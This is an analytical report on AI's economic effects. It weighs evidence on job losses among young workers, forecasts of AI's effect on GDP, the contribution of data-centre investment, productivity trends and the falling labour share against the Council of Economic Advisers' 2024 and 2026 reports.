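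The July follow-up added results by place and age. Exposure hardly differed among large regions, where highly exposed workers made up 18.5 to 20.5 percent of employment. Within regions, exposure was highest in dense cities, while vulnerable workers were more common in rural areas. Only one local area ranked in the top 25 for both exposure and vulnerability, so a program to help highly exposed places would mostly miss the places with the most vulnerable workers. Exposure was lowest among workers under 25, and vulnerability increased with age after that. The Council worried that older workers would have less time to recoup the cost of retraining.

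The Council also looked for effects that AI had already had. Vulnerable occupations were growing more slowly than exposed occupations with more difficult work, and workers had become slightly less likely to move into them. But the gap in growth had existed for nearly two decades, since long before ChatGPT, so older software could explain it just as well. Exposure explained little of the difference in employment growth across industries in 2023. The Council thought it was probably too early to tell, and said that its method could not predict total employment or when any effects would arrive.

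### Employment since ChatGPT

Economists who look at the whole workforce have still found little effect from AI. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, compared the mix of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable over the first 33 months, as its researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's 2026 work again found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They called the effects on the labor market "small and somewhat mixed", with some impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and thought most of the transition was still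 to come.

Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in the records of ADP, a payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The gap is

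1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. It had been 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

This is almost the reverse of what the Council's results by age suggested. The Council's measure gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it cannot distinguish a new programmer from one with 20 years' experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at replacing knowledge people learn from books and courses than knowledge they pick up on the job. The gap also came mainly from reduced hiring, which affects people who do not have a job yet.

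Another of the Stanford economists' findings fits the Council's approach better. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they used it to help with their work. This supports the Council's distinction between replacing and assisting workers. It doesn't necessarily support using difficulty to tell the two apart, because the economists looked at how people used Anthropic's Claude.

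It is less clear that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) pointed out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remained when they excluded technology firms. But the gap shrank when they accounted for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap was smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

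Government records show a similar pattern. In *You’re (not) Hired*, Census Bureau economist Tucker (2026) compared combinations of industry and state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. He estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study by Atkinson and Yamco (2026), also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. Since different data show the same pattern, the drop in hiring is probably real, though how much of it AI caused is uncertain. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* was more cautious and called claims of harm to particular groups premature.

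A degree gives less protection than the 2016 estimates implied. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, found that new graduates with the most exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Both findings can be true, because Fairlie and Wu looked mainly at recent graduates as a whole, so losses in a few majors could fail to show up in the average. Graduates who take worse jobs also don't count as unemployed.

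The Council's warning about women also has some support. Smith (2026) found in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree. The Council found the most vulnerable workers in this education group, but the difference in growth rates does not show that AI was responsible.

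The largest estimate of missing jobs came in November 2026 from two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. The researchers attributed the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes other than AI. The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. The actual decline, which does not depend on that assumption, was about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

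## Estimates of AI's effect on growth

In 2016 the White House could cite no measurable effect of AI on growth, and the closest evidence was the small boost from industrial robots. By 2026 the Council had collected forecasts of how much AI would raise GDP, which ranged from 1 to 45 percent, and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Productivity growth had also picked up, though economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to it.

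### From better predictions to higher output

In the 2024 Economic Report, the Council of Economic Advisers treated AI as a way of making predictions, in a very broad sense. A language model predicts words, and a fruit-picking robot predicts from sensor data whether a fruit is ripe and how to detach it. Developers build a model by running an algorithm over training data with a lot of computing power. The finished model turns new data into a prediction, which a person or machine then has to act on.

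That last step can prevent automation even when the predictions are good. A self-driving model is useless in an older car that lacks the right sensors. Robots have trouble handling flexible materials, and people may not want to leave some decisions to a machine. Firms may therefore have to buy equipment and reorganize their work before a better model makes them more productive.

The Council also expected diminishing returns from data and computing power, with each addition improving a model less than the last, just as extra workers add less to a factory's output once they start getting in each other's way. It concluded that the speed of progress would depend heavily on new ideas, and less on adding resources.

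Later evidence mostly contradicts this. In 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers itself wrote that developers had improved their models partly "by throwing more resources at the problem". The computing power used to train a model had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which is fast enough to produce large gains despite diminishing returns. Small improvements in accuracy also matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time, but raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent per step increases that to 90 percent. New ideas mattered too. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

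Some of the Council's 2026 claims became outdated even faster. In January and April, it wrote that AI agents could not carry out substantive projects by themselves and that the length of the software tasks they could complete was doubling every seven months. Both claims came from research published in March 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026. By then, public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

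Companies get much of their data from users and can use AI to tailor products to each person. In the 2024 chapter, the Council of Economic Advisers warned that a company could also use AI to charge some customers more, steer them toward its own products, or exploit their weaknesses. The Council argued that early decisions about a technology have the most influence on its eventual effects, so the choice of safeguards would be critical. Trump's economists, by contrast, have treated regulation mainly as a cost.

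### The range of forecasts

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the Council of Economic Advisers listed nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP. The lowest came from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Estimates from Oxford Economics, Goldman Sachs and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) were mostly in the middle. The highest ten-year forecast came from a paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements.

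These forecasts show how much larger GDP would be at the end of the period, so they look bigger than the growth they imply in each year. Goldman Sachs's 7 percent over ten years, for example, works out at

1.07^(1/10) − 1 = 0.7 percent a year

| Forecast | Increase in GDP | Period | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | 0.1 points |
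| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 0.2–0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 points |
| PwC | 1–15% | 10 years | 0.1–1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points |

Two other studies estimated long-run gains without specifying when they would occur. The consultancy McKinsey estimated 2.4 to 4.1 percent, and Cristian Alonso and colleagues estimated 4.7 to 19.5 percent. For comparison, the Council put the gain from the earlier information technology revolution at about 14 percent.

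Much of the disagreement is about what share of the economy AI will affect. If AI cuts costs by 20 percent in activities that make up 5 percent of the economy, the direct gain is about 1 percent of GDP. If it does the same across half the economy, the gain is 10 percent. Aldasoro and colleagues got their high figures by assuming that AI would affect every sector at least somewhat.

The ninth estimate is an annual growth rate rather than a ten-year total. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson calculated that if machines could do every human task, the economy would grow by 45 percent a year. At that rate it would double in less than two years and reach 41 times its original size after ten. The Council's summary range, from 1 percent to "more than 45 percent", mixes this annual rate with the ten-year totals. In April the Council removed Hanson's number from the table but kept the range.

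The Council accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the intellectual tasks that people can, might bring explosive growth. It left AGI out of its analysis because it considered current AI "specialized". This is defensible in a report based on current data, but AI could change the growth rate without doing every job if it sped up research, the source of much of the growth in total factor productivity. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already doing so to some extent, and they cite the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, quoted Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh as saying that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. The Council did not estimate the effects of AI that goes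 beyond ordinary automation but falls short of AGI.

The Council also gave no numbers for AI's separate effects on the three sources of growth, which are labor, capital and total factor productivity. It wrote that rich countries grow mainly through total factor productivity, but that the gains from a new technology take years to appear. Much of the productivity growth of the 1990s, for example, came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. The Council therefore relied on earlier signs such as investment, model performance and adoption. These signs indicate a lot of activity in AI, but not which row of the table is right.

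### What data centers have added to GDP

Both 2026 reports include the Council's calculation that AI-related investment increased GDP "by an annualized rate of 1.3 percent" in the first half of 2025. The Council thought this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts. But Acemoglu and the others were estimating how much more the economy could produce by using AI, while the 1.3 percent measures spending on AI. When a bakery buys an American-made oven, the oven counts toward GDP that year even if the bakery never uses it.

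Growth at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent for six months raises GDP by only about 0.65 percent, but the Council's footnote mistakenly describes the full 1.3 percent as the effect on the level of GDP.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated that the data center boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to work out what would have happened if spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Actual spending exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. This happens to be the same number as the Council's, but it measures the extra spending before any adjustment for imports.

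Imports explain almost all of the gap between 1.3 and 0.3. GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, with $75 million going to servers from Taiwan and $25 million to American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending, which was 1.3 percent of GDP, went on imports. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 percent of GDP. His model also allows for people spending their extra income and for higher interest rates discouraging other investment, but these effects roughly cancel out.

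The Council did not explain whether it had subtracted imports, but its other figures suggest that it had not. It reported that investment in information processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28 percent in the first half of 2025, and that this category made up a quarter of US investment. Private investment is about 18 percent of GDP, so the category is about 4.5 percent, and

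28 percent × 0.045 = 1.3 percent

If this is how the Council got its number, it counted imported chips as American production and included software unrelated to AI. Furman's estimate is the better guide to how much the boom has added to GDP so far. As he points out, it comes from a single model, and the trade data suggest that the import share could be even higher, which would make the effect smaller.

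Neither number is a good guide to AI's long-run effect. A server from Taiwan can make American workers just as productive as one from Texas, and Furman left out any gains from using the equipment. For now the boom adds to demand faster than to supply. According to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026), Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson warned of the effect on prices and called the timing and scale of productivity gains uncertain.

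The stock market is a further risk. When Furman included the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the total effect on GDP doubled to 0.6 percent. If both the boom and the stock gains disappeared, growth in his model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. That would not be a recession, but he cautioned that the model might not be reliable here.

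The Council compared AI investment to the railroads, on which spending peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854. Furman's estimate of current spending on data centers and their equipment is similar, at about 2.5 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects an average of 3.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railroad, canal or highway booms. But about two thirds of the cost of a large AI campus is computer equipment, and he warns investors that it could become obsolete. Railroad track lasts much longer than computer chips, so each dollar spent on AI may produce less lasting capital.

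### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is the period in which industrializing countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI could cause another one. It ranked the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third:

- **Investment.** American companies received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China. The Chinese government was expected to spend another $56 billion in 2025. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, although the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the global total.
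- **Performance.** About half of the world's 331 large AI systems were American in 2024. But seven countries had models among the top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States.
- **Adoption.** Americans accounted for only 19 percent of ChatGPT's web traffic. Middle-income countries made up half of global AI use in 2024, and low-income countries less than 1 percent.

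These figures show an American lead in building AI, but growth depends mostly on using it. In the 19th century, a country had to build factories and railroads to gain much from industrialization, but a company in Brazil can use an American AI model over the internet soon after its release. The Council reported that the price of using AI was falling at least ninefold a year. Some poor countries lack the electricity and internet access to use these models. A growing gap between the poorest countries and the rest of the world is therefore more plausible than one between the United States and Europe or China.

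A divergence between rich and poor countries may also depend on whose work AI replaces. In the study by Alonso and colleagues, rich countries pull ahead if AI mainly replaces unskilled labor. But when Biden's Council measured exposure to AI in 2024, it found that the least educated Americans were the least exposed. If that holds in other countries, the case for a second divergence is weaker.

The Council also found it unsurprising that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, had grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year since late 2022, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7 countries. This comparison is poor evidence of AI's effect on growth, because the United States and Japan belong to both groups and other Pax Silica members, such as Qatar, differ from the G7 in many ways besides AI.

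Trump's economists used the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to argue for three kinds of policy. The first was deregulation, including faster permits for data centers and fewer state rules on AI. The second was infrastructure, with tax breaks for data center equipment and more power plants, since AI data centers could use 7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. The third was exporting American technology, such as the $40 billion of AI chips the European Union agreed to buy.

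The Council estimated that deregulation would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to growth each year for two decades. That is more than Acemoglu expects from AI itself, but the estimate covers the whole economy, so it does not show how much the policies would help AI. The Council's main evidence of a boom also predates most of the policies. Its 1.3 percent figure is for the first half of 2025, while Trump signed the tax law on 4 July and the order on data center permits on 23 July. Furman dates the start of the boom to mid-2024, when Biden was president. The policies may still have encouraged later spending.

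Selling chips abroad brings money to American companies, but it also helps other countries catch up, which works against a divergence. By the Council's count, almost all Chinese AI models were trained on American hardware.

### Productivity since 2022

Measured output per hour has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Optimists think AI's benefits are starting to appear. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported on the theory that productivity follows a J-curve. Companies first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, which holds back measured productivity, and only later see the benefits. On this view, the "harvest phase", when those benefits appear,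 began in 2025.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. Carollo and colleagues found that the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, and that most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026. They concluded that AI's effect on total productivity had been small, though they expected large effects eventually. Furman is slightly more positive and thinks gains from AI are beginning to appear, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

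The latest productivity data do not settle whether AI has raised growth. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualized rate for a single quarter, and quarterly rates are volatile. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than was typical in the 2010s but slightly below the average since 2022, even though many more people were using AI.

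The past year's productivity growth is weak evidence against the lower forecasts and stronger evidence against the idea that AI has already produced very large gains. Earlier in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. That revision is as large as the most Acemoglu expects AI to add. By contrast, if AI were already adding the 1.8 points a year at the low end of Aldasoro's forecast, everything else would have contributed only 0.3 points to productivity growth in the past year. The high forecasts could still prove correct, but only if most of the gains come later.

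### Jobs and the labor share

The Council of Economic Advisers relied on Jevons' paradox to analyze AI's effect on jobs. The paradox is named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal increased the demand for it. The Council had already argued in 2019 that AI could increase demand for workers in the same way, by lowering prices and raising sales. The best example in the 2026 chapter is radiologists. Some people expected AI to replace them, but their employment is at a historic high.

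Where demand does not grow enough, as in farming, workers have to find other jobs. Most Americans now work in kinds of jobs that have appeared since 1940, and the Council expects AI to create new kinds of work too. It says this might not happen if AI becomes able to work as independently as people do. The Council gives that possibility only one sentence, but it deserves more attention because AI agents can now complete some tasks that would take a person several days.

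The labor share also appears to be falling. Newsroom America reported that businesses' labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Unless their prices also fell, workers' share of the income from that output went down. On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of national income that quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may be contributing, but if its effect on productivity is still as small as the Fed economists found, it probably does not explain most of the decline.
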